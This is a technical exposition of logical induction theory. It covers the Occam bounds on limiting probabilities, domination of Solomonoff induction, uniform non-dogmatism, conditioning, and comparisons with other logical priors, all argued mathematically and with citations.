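If a program can compute the prior, the probabilities of rival hypotheses must fall in step with their complexity. Let p be a computable prior over a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses that a program can generate, and give every sentence outside the list the weight 0. The resulting weighting is approximable from below and sums to at most 1. Since 2^(−κ) is the largest such weighting up to a constant factor, there is a constant A such that

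p(H) ≤ A · 2^(−κ(H)) for every hypothesis H in the list.

A depends on the length of the shortest program for p. If that program has 200 bits, A is about 2^200, so a hypothesis of 1,000 bits has a probability of at most about 2^(−800).

The prior that gives 90% to a hypothesis with a random thousand-digit number does not violate this ceiling. Describing a number of that length takes about 3,322 bits, and a program for the prior has to contain the number, so A is at least about 2^3322. Grünwald and Vitányi discuss the extreme case, a distribution that gives one complex string probability 1. One can recover the string by computing the probabilities of all strings in order until one of them is 1, so the distribution is at least as complex as the string, up to a constant. A computable prior can favour a complex hypothesis only if the prior's description contains the information needed to identify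 that hypothesis. Because this description is finite, the prior cannot keep doing this as hypotheses grow more complex.

### A higher ceiling for the limits of a logical inductor

This argument does not cover P_∞, because P_∞ is not computable when Γ is a theory such as Peano arithmetic. A program that computed P_∞(φ) to within 0.1 would give every provable sentence an estimate above 1/2 and every refutable sentence an estimate below 1/2, and no algorithm can separate the two in this way. P_∞ cannot be approximated from below either. Estimates of P_∞(not φ) from below would give estimates of P_∞(φ) from above, and estimates from both sides would make P_∞ computable.

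With a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops, one could compute P_∞(φ) to within any ε:

1. Pick a day N and write a program that searches for a later day on which the price of φ differs from P_N(φ) by more than ε.
2. Ask the oracle whether this program ever stops.
3. If it never stops, P_N(φ) is within ε of the limit. If it does stop, try the next day.

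Because the price converges, the procedure eventually reaches a suitable day.

Programs that may consult the oracle have their own measure of complexity. Let κ′(φ) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints φ with the oracle's help. As *Limit complexities revisited [once more]* (2012) notes, there is again a largest weighting, this time among those that are approximable from below with the oracle, and up to a constant factor it equals 2^(−κ′). The construction that Gács uses to turn large weights into short programs carries over, since the oracle can supply the estimates it needs. For any list of mutually exclusive hypotheses that a program can generate, there is therefore a constant D such that

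C · 2^(−κ(H)) ≤ P_∞(H) ≤ D · 2^(−κ′(H)) for every H in the list that Γ does not refute.

One can also describe κ′ without an oracle. By a theorem in *Limit complexities revisited* (2008), κ′(x) is, up to a constant, the highest complexity that x has for infinitely many values of n, when programs receive the number n as an extra input. A large n helps because a program can use it as a time limit. The program treats any computation still running after n steps as one that will never stop, and for a large enough n this is correct in all the cases that matter.

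The oracle can make a description much shorter. If coin tosses supply the input of a self-delimiting machine, the machine halts with some probability, which was 7/8 for the toy machine with five programs. For a universal machine, the first n binary digits of this probability have a complexity of at least n bits, minus a constant, by a standard result. With the oracle, a short program can compute these digits given only the number n.

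The two bounds can be far apart on the infinite list of hypotheses of the form "the first 1 is at place n, and the n bits after it are x". Suppose n is 1,000 and x is the first 1,000 bits of the universal machine's halting probability. Up to constant factors, the floor for this hypothesis is at most 2^(−1000), and the ceiling is at least about 2^(−17). These bounds alone allow a logical inductor's limiting probability to lie anywhere in this range. They even allow it to be far above what any computable prior could give such hypotheses as n grows.

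### Why the floor is harder to satisfy than the ceiling

Both ceilings hold because the probabilities of exclusive hypotheses sum to at most 1 and a program, with or without an oracle, can compute those probabilities. Neither ceiling requires the prior to favor simplicity. For example, a prior that gives probability 1 to the first bit being 1 satisfies the ceiling for computable priors, although it gives probability 0 to H_2, H_3 and every later hypothesis in that list.

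By contrast, no computable prior over the hypotheses H_1, H_2, H_3, … satisfies the floor C · 2^(−κ) for any C > 0. The probabilities in such a prior p tend to 0, so for any number k, a program can search the list until it finds a hypothesis with probability below 2^(−k). The program consists of k, the instructions for computing p and the search routine, so the hypothesis it finds has complexity at most about log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k bits plus a constant. For k = 1,000, that is about 17 bits plus the constant, while p gives the hypothesis a probability below 2^(−1000). As k grows, the probability falls below every fixed positive multiple of 2^(−κ).

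The Occam property therefore adds a lower bound on probabilities that no computable prior over this list can satisfy, whereas an upper bound would hold even without the logical induction criterion. P_∞ can satisfy the lower bound only because P_∞ is uncomputable.

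## What follows for predicting a sequence of observations?

The Occam bounds set a separate minimum probability for each sentence. Forecasting a long series of observations requires probabilities for longer and longer sentences, and these minimums shrink as the series grows. Logical inductors also have a stronger property for this task. Their limiting probabilities are at least a fixed positive fraction of those assigned by Solomonoff induction, a general prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

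### Solomonoff induction

Suppose the observations arrive as bits, for example a 1 for each day the sun rises and a 0 for each day it does not. A predictor P assigns every finite string x a probability P(x) that the observations begin with x. If x1 is x followed by a 1, the probability of a 1 after x is P(x1)/P(x).

Solomonoff's probabilities come from a universal machine whose program is a sequence of coin tosses. The machine reads the tosses one at a time, prints bits one at a time, and may print forever. The universal semimeasure, M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

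A toy machine shows how this produces predictions. If the first toss is 0, the machine prints zeros forever. If the first two tosses are 10, it prints 010101… forever. If they are 11, it copies all later tosses to its output.

| Zeros so far | Probability that the output begins with them | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 9/14, or 64% |
| 2 | 9/16 | 17/18, or 94% |
| 3 | 17/32 | 33/34, or 97% |
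| 10 | 2049/4096 | 4097/4098, or 99.98% |

After one zero, the alternating sequence is still possible. After two zeros, only the program that prints zeros and the copying program remain, and the copying program would need a new coincidence for each further zero.

This construction favours short programs although it treats all coin tosses alike. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain this by padding programs to the same length. If all 30-bit programs are equally probable, a 10-bit program that prints x counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one, because it can be extended to 30 bits in about a million ways and the 20-bit program in only 1,024. In general, a program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(x).

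M is called a semimeasure because M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), since a universal machine may print x and then run forever without printing another bit. We can approximate M from below by running the machine on more and more inputs and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far.

M is also the largest semimeasure of this kind, up to a constant factor. If ν is any semimeasure that is approximable from below, then

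M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every string x,

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for ν and the positive constant c does not depend on ν. The reason is that the tosses begin with this program with probability 2^(−K(ν)), and the universal machine then uses the remaining tosses to imitate ν. This relation is called domination, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the same factor 2^(−K) for it.

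Solomonoff also considered a weighted average of all computable probability assignments. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) explains that no program can list exactly those assignments. Leonid Levin therefore enlarged the class to all semimeasures that are approximable from below. A program can list this larger class, which includes M.

### A logical inductor as a predictor of bits

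The symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, …, which stand for unknown bits on which Γ is silent, turn a logical inductor into a predictor. The probability of a string is the limiting probability of the sentence that spells it out. For example,

P_∞(01101) = P_∞("not b_1 and b_2 and b_3 and not b_4 and b_5").

Limit coherence implies that P_∞(x0) + P_∞(x1) = P_∞(x). Since non-dogmatism implies that P_∞(x) is never 0, the predicted probability that the next bit after x is 1, P_∞(x1)/P_∞(x), is always defined.

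The domination theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues states that for every logical inductor there is a constant B > 0 such that

P_∞(x) ≥ B · M(x) for every finite string x.

The proof of the Occam bounds uses a trader that spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on each sentence φ. By Kraft's inequality, its total spending stays within one dollar. The domination proof needs a different trader. A trader that could spend M(x) dollars on each string x could lose an unlimited amount. This is because M dominates the probabilities of a fair coin, so its values over the strings of each length add up to at least the same positive constant for every length, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. The domination proof therefore uses, for each whole number k, a trader with a single budget of one dollar for all strings. This trader buys shares in any string x whose price is below M(x)/(2(k + 1)), as judged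 by estimates of M from below, and stops when its money runs out.

The trader's holdings may be spread over strings that cannot all be correct, such as 00 and 01, so it is not obvious that they are worth much in any one world. The proof therefore considers their average payoff when the universal machine produces the bits at random. A share in x then pays $1 with probability M(x), so its average payoff is M(x) dollars. For k = 9, the trader buys each share for less than a twentieth of its average payoff, so every dollar it spends buys an average payoff of more than $20.

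Suppose that the price of some string stays far too low forever. As long as the average payoff is below $10, the trader has spent less than 50 cents and can afford to keep buying that string. The average payoff therefore eventually reaches $10, so at least one sequence of bits must pay $10 or more. Because Γ does not constrain the bits, some plausible world contains that sequence, and there the trader is at least $9 ahead. If no constant B worked, the same would be possible for every k. One trader could then follow all of these strategies with smaller and smaller stakes and exploit the prices.

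### A run of zeros

The simplest possible sequence, all zeros, illustrates the difference between the two theorems. Let K(n) be the prefix complexity of the number n. The sentence "the first n bits are 0" has complexity K(n) up to a constant, so its Occam floor is a constant multiple of 2^(−K(n)). For a typical n near 1,000, K(n) is about 17 bits plus a constant. The floor tends to 0 as n grows.

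Coherence helps a little, because a run of 2^20 zeros contains a run of 982,093 zeros. The shorter run must be at least as probable as the longer one, so it inherits the floor of the longer run, which is simpler to describe. But even the best floor that a run of n zeros can inherit from longer runs tends to 0 as n grows. These floors therefore allow P_∞ to give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1 at infinitely many points, provided that the points are far enough apart.

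Domination rules this out. Some program of ℓ bits prints zeros for ever, so M gives every run of zeros a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), however long the run is. It follows that

P_∞(n zeros) ≥ B · 2^(−ℓ) for every n.

These probabilities never increase with n and never fall below a fixed positive number, so they converge to some L > 0. The probability of another zero after n zeros is P_∞(n + 1 zeros)/P_∞(n zeros), which tends to L/L = 1. Hutter uses this argument for Bayesian predictors in general.

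The same limit also bounds the sum of the probabilities that P_∞ gives to a 1 at each step of the infinite run of zeros. If P_∞ gives the next zero a probability q, it gives a 1 the probability 1 − q, which is at most ln(1/q). The product of all these q's is L, so the sum is at most ln(1/L). For example, if B is 0.01 and ℓ is 20, then L is at least 9.5 in a billion, and the sum is at most 18.5.

After n zeros in a row, P_∞ also assigns probability L/P_∞(n zeros) to all later bits being 0, and this tends to 1 as n grows. Laplace's rule of succession does not have this property. It puts the probability of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Hutter recalls that Laplace took the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days and calculated a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not rise the next day. But by the same rule, the chance that it keeps rising for about as long again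 is one half, and the chance that it rises forever is 0, however many sunrises have been observed.

The probability that P_∞ assigns to a break in a run of zeros need not fall smoothly as the run grows. The sentence "the first n bits are 0 and the next is 1" also has complexity K(n) up to a constant. By the Occam bounds, the probability of a 1 after n zeros is therefore at least a constant multiple of 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n is a simple number. For M, Hutter proves a matching upper bound. As Rathmanner and Hutter point out, M gives a break in the pattern a higher probability after 1,000,000 identical observations than after 982,093, though both probabilities are very small. Hutter's upper bound does not carry over to P_∞, because domination only bounds P_∞ from below. A weaker upper bound follows from the one for mutually exclusive hypotheses, with complexity measured by programs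 that may consult a halting oracle.

The symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … are separate, so no finite sentence can refer to all of them. In a richer language with a predicate B(n) for "the nth bit is 1", a single sentence can express that B(n) is false for every n. This sentence has a fixed complexity and implies every finite run of zeros, so the Occam bounds alone would give all the runs the same positive lower bound on probability.

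### How the complexity of the source limits the total error

The argument for zeros extends to sources that involve chance. Let μ be a computable source, meaning a program can compute the probability μ(x) that the data begin with x. Examples are a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a weather model that makes rain more likely after rain. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for μ.

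The error bound takes three steps.

1. P_∞ dominates M, and M dominates μ. Together these facts give P_∞(x) ≥ B · c · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x). Taking logarithms, ln(μ(x)/P_∞(x)) is at most K(μ) · ln 2 + d for every string x, where d = ln(1/(B · c)) does not depend on the source.
2. Both μ(x) and P_∞(x) are products of the probabilities that they give to each bit of x after the bits before it. The logarithm in step 1 is therefore a sum with one term for each bit.
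3. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the prediction is q, the expected value of the term for that bit is at least 2(p − q)². This is Pinsker's inequality. For p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, for example, the expected term is 0.0216 and 2(p − q)² is 0.02.

Adding up the expected terms for all bits gives

expected total of (p − q)² ≤ ½ · (K(μ) · ln 2 + d).

Rathmanner and Hutter's bound for M is K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. They add the squared errors for both values of the next bit, which doubles the total, so the two bounds agree.

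For a source of 100 bits, the bound is about 35 plus the constant d/2. If we ignore the constant, P_∞ is wrong by ten percentage points or more on at most about 3,500 bits of an infinite sequence, on average. The figure doubles for a source of 200 bits. Because the total is finite, the errors tend to 0 with probability 1.

The simpler the source, therefore, the lower the limit on P_∞'s total error. The bound does not imply that the source is probably simple. It also does not establish when the errors will have stopped. Hutter makes this last point about M, whose bound on total error does not guarantee that the next prediction will be accurate after a given number of observations.

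When the source is a deterministic computable sequence, one can count mistakes directly. Each time P_∞ gives the actual next bit a probability of at most 1/2, the probability of the whole string falls by at least half. That probability never falls below B · c · 2^(−K(μ)), so this happens at most K(μ) + log₂(1/(B · c)) times. For M, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the errors at about 1.4 per bit of a program that generates the sequence.

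P_∞ can also learn from some sources that no program can compute, such as a coin whose probability of heads θ is an uncomputable number. Hutter shows that M predicts such a coin well because it dominates Laplace's rule, which is computable, and the same holds for P_∞. Laplace's rule gives each string of n tosses with k heads a probability of 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of such strings. Under the true source, these strings are all equally probable, so each has a probability of at most 1 divided by their number. The true probability is therefore at most n + 1 times the probability Laplace's rule gives. By the same three steps, the expected total squared error over n tosses is at most ½ · ln(n + 1) plus a constant. For a million tosses, that is about 7 plus the constant. The total may grow without limit here, but the average error per toss tends to 0.

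### Why the bound does not apply to the prices of a given day

The error bound applies to P_∞, which no program can compute. A logical inductor's prices on day n are computable, and no computable predictor can have such a bound for every computable source. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence bit by bit, each time computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit given the earlier ones and choosing a value that is no more likely than the other. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor gives every bit of it a probability of at most 1/2.

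To apply the argument to a logical inductor, suppose that after n observations we predict the next bit from the prices on day f(n), where f is a computable function that may grow extremely fast. This predictor is computable, so there is a computable sequence on which its squared error is at least 1/4 on every bit. Its total squared error on that sequence is infinite, while that of P_∞ is finite. Therefore, no computable f grows fast enough for the prices on day f(n) to satisfy the guarantee that holds for P_∞.

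M has the same difficulty. M can be approximated from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and Sterkenburg proves that these ratios cannot be. A program can only produce estimates that converge to them, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. The same is true of P_∞'s predictions, since the prices converge. Sterkenburg, who also doubts that simplicity explains M's success, points out that anyone using M must at some point stop improving the estimate and make a prediction. If they use a computable rule to decide when to stop, their predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, they do not have a method they can carry out.

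### Infinitely many axioms at once

A run of zeros is one example of infinitely many sentences all being true together, and scientific and mathematical theories often have this form. Suppose Γ contains only the rules of first-order logic, and the language has a symbol "∈" that Γ has no axioms about. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are an infinite set of sentences that describe how "∈" behaves. If P_∞ gave each axiom a probability of 1/2 independently of the others, the first n would all hold with probability 2^(−n), and the theory as a whole would have probability 0.

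The theorem of uniform non-dogmatism states that if a program can list the sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and they are jointly consistent with Γ, then there is an ε > 0 such that P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. For example, let φ_n be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, every one of these conjunctions has a limiting probability of at least ε, and so does ZFC as a whole. The Occam bounds can't establish a single ε for every n, because the complexity of φ_n grows with n.

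In the proof, a trader buys shares in any sentence on the list whose price is below 1/(k + 1), up to k + 1 shares in all, so it spends at most one dollar. On every day, some plausible world makes the whole list true. All the trader's shares pay out in that world, and its holdings are worth at least k dollars after costs. Unlike the domination proof, this proof does not need to average over incompatible strings.

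One can combine this trader with the one for the Occam bounds, although the published proofs do not do so. Let e be a program that lists sentences, and let K(e) be its prefix complexity. For each such program, the new trader buys up to k + 1 shares in the sentences on its list while their price is below 2^(−K(e))/(k + 1), again using estimates from below. It spends at most 2^(−K(e)) dollars on each list and one dollar in total. If the sentences on a list are consistent with Γ, all the shares from that list pay out together in some plausible world. Hence there is a single constant C′ > 0 such that

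P_∞(φ) ≥ C′ · 2^(−K(e)) for every sentence φ on the list of e,

for every program e whose list is consistent with Γ. This is an Occam bound for whole theories, in which the length of the shortest description of the axioms takes the place of κ(φ). For ZFC, a short program generates all the axioms, so ε need not be smaller than C′ times 2 to the power of minus that program's length.

### Where P_∞ exceeds M

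P_∞ strictly dominates M, which means that it dominates M and is not dominated by M. For any constant factor, however large, some string is more probable under P_∞ than under M by more than that factor. This is consistent with M being the largest semimeasure approximable from below, because P_∞ is not approximable from below.

The proof uses the set A_0 of programs that stop on input 0 and output 0, and the set A_1 of programs that stop on input 0 and output 1. A program can list each set by running all programs in parallel. But no algorithm can separate the two sets, that is, answer "yes" for every member of A_1, "no" for every member of A_0, and either "yes" or "no" for any other program. Given such an algorithm, one could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no", so either answer would be wrong.

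We number all programs and let the ith bit be the answer for the ith program. The bits separate A_0 from A_1 exactly when "not b_i" is true for each member of A_0 and "b_i" is true for each member of A_1. A program can generate these sentences, and they are consistent with one another and with Γ. By uniform non-dogmatism, P_∞ therefore gives a positive probability to the bits being a correct set of answers.

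M gives this event probability 0. Suppose instead that it gave it 10%. Then one could compute correct answers by a kind of vote:

1. Choose a length so great that the beginnings of correct sequences, cut off at that length, have a total weight of at most 12% under M. There are finitely many of these beginnings, so a program can contain them all.
2. To answer for the nth program, estimate M from below on longer strings that extend these beginnings, until the strings found have a total weight of more than 8%.
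3. Give the answer that the nth bit has in the majority of these strings, by weight.

The winning side has a weight of more than 4%. If its answer were wrong, the correct sequences would have a weight of less than 12% − 4% = 8%, which contradicts the assumption that they have 10%. The vote would therefore always be right and would separate the two sets, which no algorithm can do.

Another example is the set of completions of Peano arithmetic, which are the consistent ways of marking every sentence true or false that make all the axioms true. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) recalls that no algorithm with access to random bits produces a completion with positive probability. P_∞ gives completions a positive total probability, but M gives them 0 because it describes the output of a random program. This is why one cannot get reasonable beliefs about arithmetic by letting each bit stand for the truth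 of a sentence and conditioning M on more axioms every day. The probability of the axioms so far would tend to 0, and the conditional probabilities, which divide by it, could behave erratically.

The two domination results also let us compare how well P_∞ and M predict a whole sequence. A common penalty for a prediction is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. Over any sequence of observations, P_∞'s total penalty exceeds M's by at most log₂(1/B) bits. But for any number of bits, there is a string on which M's total penalty exceeds P_∞'s by more than that number.

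### Conditioning on observations

So far, the observations have entered only through conditional probabilities such as P_∞(x1)/P_∞(x). The theorem of closure under conditioning shows that learning this way preserves all the properties of a logical inductor. For any sentence ψ consistent with Γ, such as a record of the first thousand bits, the price of a sentence φ given ψ is P_n(φ and ψ)/P_n(ψ), or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. These conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory that consists of Γ and ψ.

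The proof turns a trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the original prices. Suppose ψ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10 cents, so the price of φ given ψ is 25 cents. When the original trader buys a share of φ at 25 cents, the new trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells a quarter of a share of ψ. The sale brings in the 10 cents needed for the purchase. If ψ is false, the combined trades are worth nothing. If ψ is true, they are worth 75 cents when φ is true and −25 cents when it is false, the same as buying φ for 25 cents.

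A second version of the theorem covers evidence that keeps arriving. If an efficient program generates the sentences ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, …, and they are jointly consistent with Γ, then conditioning the prices of day n on the first n sentences gives a logical inductor over Γ together with the entire sequence. For instance, one could start with no axioms and condition on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one by one. This is possible because uniform non-dogmatism keeps the joint probability of the axioms added up to any point above a fixed positive number. The requirement that a program generate the sentences limits how the theorem applies to empirical data. The results of endless coin tosses will almost certainly not come from any program, so the theorem covers only a finite record of them.

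The Occam bounds hold again for the conditional prices, but with a new constant. The next estimate, which is not part of the published theorem, shows how much the constant can fall. A program can print "φ and ψ" by running the shortest programs for φ and for ψ, so its complexity is at most κ(φ) + κ(ψ) plus a constant a. Therefore, if Γ and ψ together do not refute φ,

P_∞(φ given ψ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ) − κ(ψ) − a)/P_∞(ψ).

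If ψ records a thousand coin tosses, 2^(−κ(ψ)) is extremely small, but P_∞(ψ) is usually about as small. The earlier count for strings of 1,000 bits implies that, for over 99% of possible records, the floor for φ falls by a factor of at most about 210 million times a constant, rather than 2^1000.

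## Is the preference for simplicity built in or derived?

The Occam bounds are derived from the logical induction criterion, whose definition makes no reference to simplicity. Some earlier methods for assigning probabilities to sentences have a similar lower bound on probabilities only because their designers chose a weighting of sentences at the start. However, the proof of the Occam bounds is not specific to simplicity, since it gives a lower bound for every weighting that is approximable from below and sums to at most 1, including some that favour long sentences. The weighting 2^(−κ) is special because it is the largest of these, up to a constant factor.

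### Theories built from random sentences

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski defined a prior by building theories from random sentences. A grammar generates each candidate sentence piece by piece, choosing each piece with a fixed probability. At each step in writing a variable's number, for example, it chooses each of the ten digits with probability 1/11 and stops with probability 1/11. If a candidate contradicts the sentences accepted so far, the process discards it and draws another. The process never ends, and the prior P_L(φ) is the probability that it accepts φ at some point.

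These probabilities are coherent. Once the accepted sentences imply φ, the process can't accept a sentence that contradicts φ, and it will accept φ when the grammar eventually produces it. Provable sentences therefore have probability 1, and refutable ones have probability 0. No program can carry out the process exactly, because there is no general test for contradictions. But a program can approximate it by running it repeatedly, searching longer for contradictions each time, and counting how often φ appears before its negation. Demski proves that this frequency converges to P_L(φ).

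The floor follows almost at once. Let G(φ) be the probability that the grammar produces φ in a single draw. If φ does not contradict itself, the process accepts it as the first sentence with a probability of at least G(φ), so

P_L(φ) ≥ G(φ).

The same argument applied to the negation gives P_L(φ) ≤ 1 − G(not φ) if φ is not provable. These bounds have the form of the Occam bounds with C = 1, but with G in place of 2^(−κ). The lower bound is small for long sentences because each additional piece multiplies G(φ) by a number below 1. Jeremy Hahn restates the proposal with weights proportional to 2^(−length), which makes the choice to favor short sentences explicit.

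The floor depends on the choice of weights. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later variant by Sam Eisenstat that starts from any distribution giving every sentence a positive probability, and checks only for contradictions in propositional logic. If that distribution produced a particular thousand-page sentence half the time, the sentence would have a prior probability of at least 1/2, provided it passed the check.

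Length in symbols also differs from prefix complexity. The claim that the first million constants are all 0 contains more than a million symbols when written as a conjunction. If the grammar gives no symbol a probability above 1/2, the claim's weight is below 2^(−1,000,000), although its prefix complexity is only about 29 bits plus a constant. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modification that removes this difference by sampling programs instead of sentences. A universal machine reads random bits and prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. The weight of a whole theory then depends on the length of the programs that list it. Logical inductors satisfy a similar Occam bound for whole theories, but the modified prior has this dependence built in through its use of random bits.

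### Probability spread over models

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, want a prior that rules out nothing possible and can learn general laws. They appeal to Cournot's principle, which says that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Anything possible therefore needs a positive probability.

Their construction uses models in which every true claim of the form "some x has property F" is true of an x that the language can name. They list all sentences that are true in at least one such model, choose for each sentence one such model in which it is true, and give the ith model probability 1/(i(i + 1)). The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the chosen models in which it is true, so the ith sentence has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

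This floor depends on a sentence's place in the list. If the list runs from the shortest sentences to the longest and the language has ten symbols, a sentence of 20 symbols comes no later than about place 1.1 · 10^20, so its floor is at least about 8 · 10^(−41). But the construction works for any order, and a long sentence placed first would have a floor of 1/2. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* also proves that a prior gives all the listed sentences a positive probability exactly when it is a weighted average, with positive weights, of probability assignments that each make one listed sentence certain. The weights need not fall with complexity.

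This prior can become certain of a general law. Let B(i) mean that raven number i is black. As the number of black ravens observed grows, with no exceptions, the probability that all ravens are black tends to 1. Demski's prior does not have this property, as Demski points out. One can see why from the following sentence ψ:

"Raven 1 is black, the raven after any black raven is black, and some raven is not black."

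In first-order logic, ψ is consistent, because a model may contain extra objects that counting up from 1 never reaches. It also implies B(n) for every ordinary number n, so no observation of a black raven counts against it. Suppose the general law starts out ten times as probable as ψ. The two exclude each other and both predict every observation, so the probability of the law can never exceed 10/11, about 91%.

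The same applies to a logical inductor if Γ does not refute ψ, because non-dogmatism ensures that the limiting probability of ψ is above zero. It can still become nearly certain that every raven with an ordinary number is black, and its remaining doubt is about the extra objects.

### Weighted neutrality

Paul Christiano's *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* deals with reasoners that have limited computing power. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 announcement, *New report*, Christiano suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating those probabilities on observations. The main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency without losing useful inferences.

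Garrabrant described Christiano's approach as favouring neutrality more strongly for simple sentences than for complex ones. This requires a rule for how strongly to favour neutrality for each sentence. To illustrate, one such rule (not Christiano's algorithm) gives the sentences in a finite list of consistent sentences positive weights w(φ) that sum to at most 1. It then chooses the coherent probabilities P that maximise the sum of w(φ) · ln P(φ). Because the logarithm falls steeply near 0, this rule avoids very low probabilities, especially for sentences with large weights.

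The floor on P(φ) is again the chosen weight, w(φ). Suppose we shift a small share ε of all probability onto worlds where φ is true. The term for φ rises by about ε · w(φ) · (1/P(φ) − 1), and the other terms together fall by at most about ε · (1 − w(φ)). If the sum was already as large as possible, the rise cannot exceed the fall, which simplifies to P(φ) ≥ w(φ). The floor falls with complexity only if w does, and a w that favoured sentences containing the letter "e" would produce a floor that favoured them too.

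### Floors and certainty about general laws

A method cannot combine such a floor with certainty about all true general laws if a program's estimates are to converge to its probabilities. A second MIRI *New report* (2014) summarises a result of this kind that Will Sawin and Demski wrote up in July 2013. It concerns statements of two forms:

- "Every x has property R", where a calculation can check R for each x. Logicians call these Π1 statements, and Goldbach's conjecture is an example.
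- "For every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a calculation can check R for each pair. These are Π2 statements. An example is the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

Sawin and Demski prove that if a computable probability distribution converges to certainty on true Π1 statements and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 statements.

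A short argument, which may not be the paper's own, shows how certainty about true Π1 statements conflicts with a floor on the limits of true Π2 statements. Suppose that computable prices converge to coherent limits, that every true Π1 statement has limit 1, and that every true Π2 statement φ has a limit of at least f(φ), where f is computable and always positive.

1. If the Π2 statement φ is false, there is a number a for which no y satisfies R(a, y). "No y satisfies R(a, y)" is then a true Π1 statement, so its limit is 1. It contradicts φ, so the limit of φ is 0.
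2. If φ is true, its limit is at least f(φ).
3. A program with a halting oracle can compute the limit to within f(φ)/3 and so determine which of the two cases holds.

But no program can decide the truth of every Π2 statement, even with a halting oracle, so the assumptions cannot all hold.

If Γ proves no falsehoods, the Occam bounds imply a floor of the kind in step 2, because the length of φ gives a computable upper bound on κ(φ). A logical inductor must therefore remain less than certain of some true Π1 statements. For an inductor over Peano arithmetic, one such statement is "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

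The prior of Hutter and colleagues avoids the conflict differently. If every number term in the language names an ordinary number, then the prior, conditioned on suitable axioms, gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. By the argument above, no program's estimates can converge to all of the prior's probabilities.

| | Weighting that the designer chooses | Floor for a possible sentence φ | Can a program's estimates converge to the probabilities? | Certainty about general laws in the limit? |
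|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's prior | a grammar | G(φ) | yes | not in general |
| Prior of Hutter and colleagues | weights on a list of models | 1/(i(i + 1)) for the ith sentence | not for arithmetic | yes, for laws true in a model of the required kind |
| Logical inductor | none in the criterion | C · 2^(−κ(φ)) | yes | not in general |

### A floor for every effective weighting

The proof of the Occam bounds uses only two facts about the weights 2^(−κ): they are approximable from below, and they sum to at most 1. It therefore works for any weighting w with these two properties. For every logical inductor and every such w, there is a constant C_w > 0 such that

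P_∞(φ) ≥ C_w · w(φ) for every sentence φ that Γ does not refute.

The proof uses a trader that spends at most w(φ) dollars on each sentence φ, in place of the 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for the Occam bounds. For each k, one version of the trader estimates w from below and buys shares in φ while their price is below w(φ)/k. It can lose at most a dollar in total. If Γ does not disprove φ and the price stays below w(φ)/k, the w(φ) dollars buy at least k shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world. If no constant C_w worked, this would happen for every k, and a combination of these traders would exploit the prices, as in the domination proof. The same argument applied to negations gives P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C_w · w(not φ) if Γ does not prove φ.

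Nothing here requires w to favour short sentences. For example, we can list the sentences with more than a million symbols, give the ith one weight 1/(i(i + 1)), and give all others weight 0. The resulting floor is positive for every unrefuted long sentence and zero for the short ones.

A weighting can cover all sentences and still repeatedly favour longer sentences over shorter ones. One such weighting groups the sentences by length into blocks of 1 to 10 symbols, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000 and so on, lists the longest sentences of each block first, and gives the i-th sentence in the full list the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). Every sentence of 100 symbols then has a higher floor than any sentence of 11 symbols.

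These floors do not conflict with the Occam bounds, because a limiting probability can lie above many floors at once. They do not add anything to the Occam bounds either, apart from possibly better constants. Since 2^(−κ) is the largest weighting of this kind up to a constant factor, there is a c > 0 such that 2^(−κ(φ)) ≥ c · w(φ) for every φ, and hence

P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) ≥ C · c · w(φ) for every φ that Γ does not refute.

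The general theorem thus follows from the Occam bounds in one line, and the Occam bounds are the special case w = 2^(−κ). No other weighting that satisfies the two conditions can raise the lower bound by more than a constant factor.

As with computable priors, any sentence that w weights heavily must have a short description, up to a constant that depends on w. The first sentence in the list of long ones has more than a million symbols, but a short program can find it by following the list's rule.

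### Finite budgets and effective procedures

A trader's possible losses must stay below some limit, and there are infinitely many sentences, so its budgets for those sentences must shrink. But the budgets must shrink whatever order the sentences are listed in, as must the probabilities of rival hypotheses, so the limit does not explain why complexity in particular should matter.

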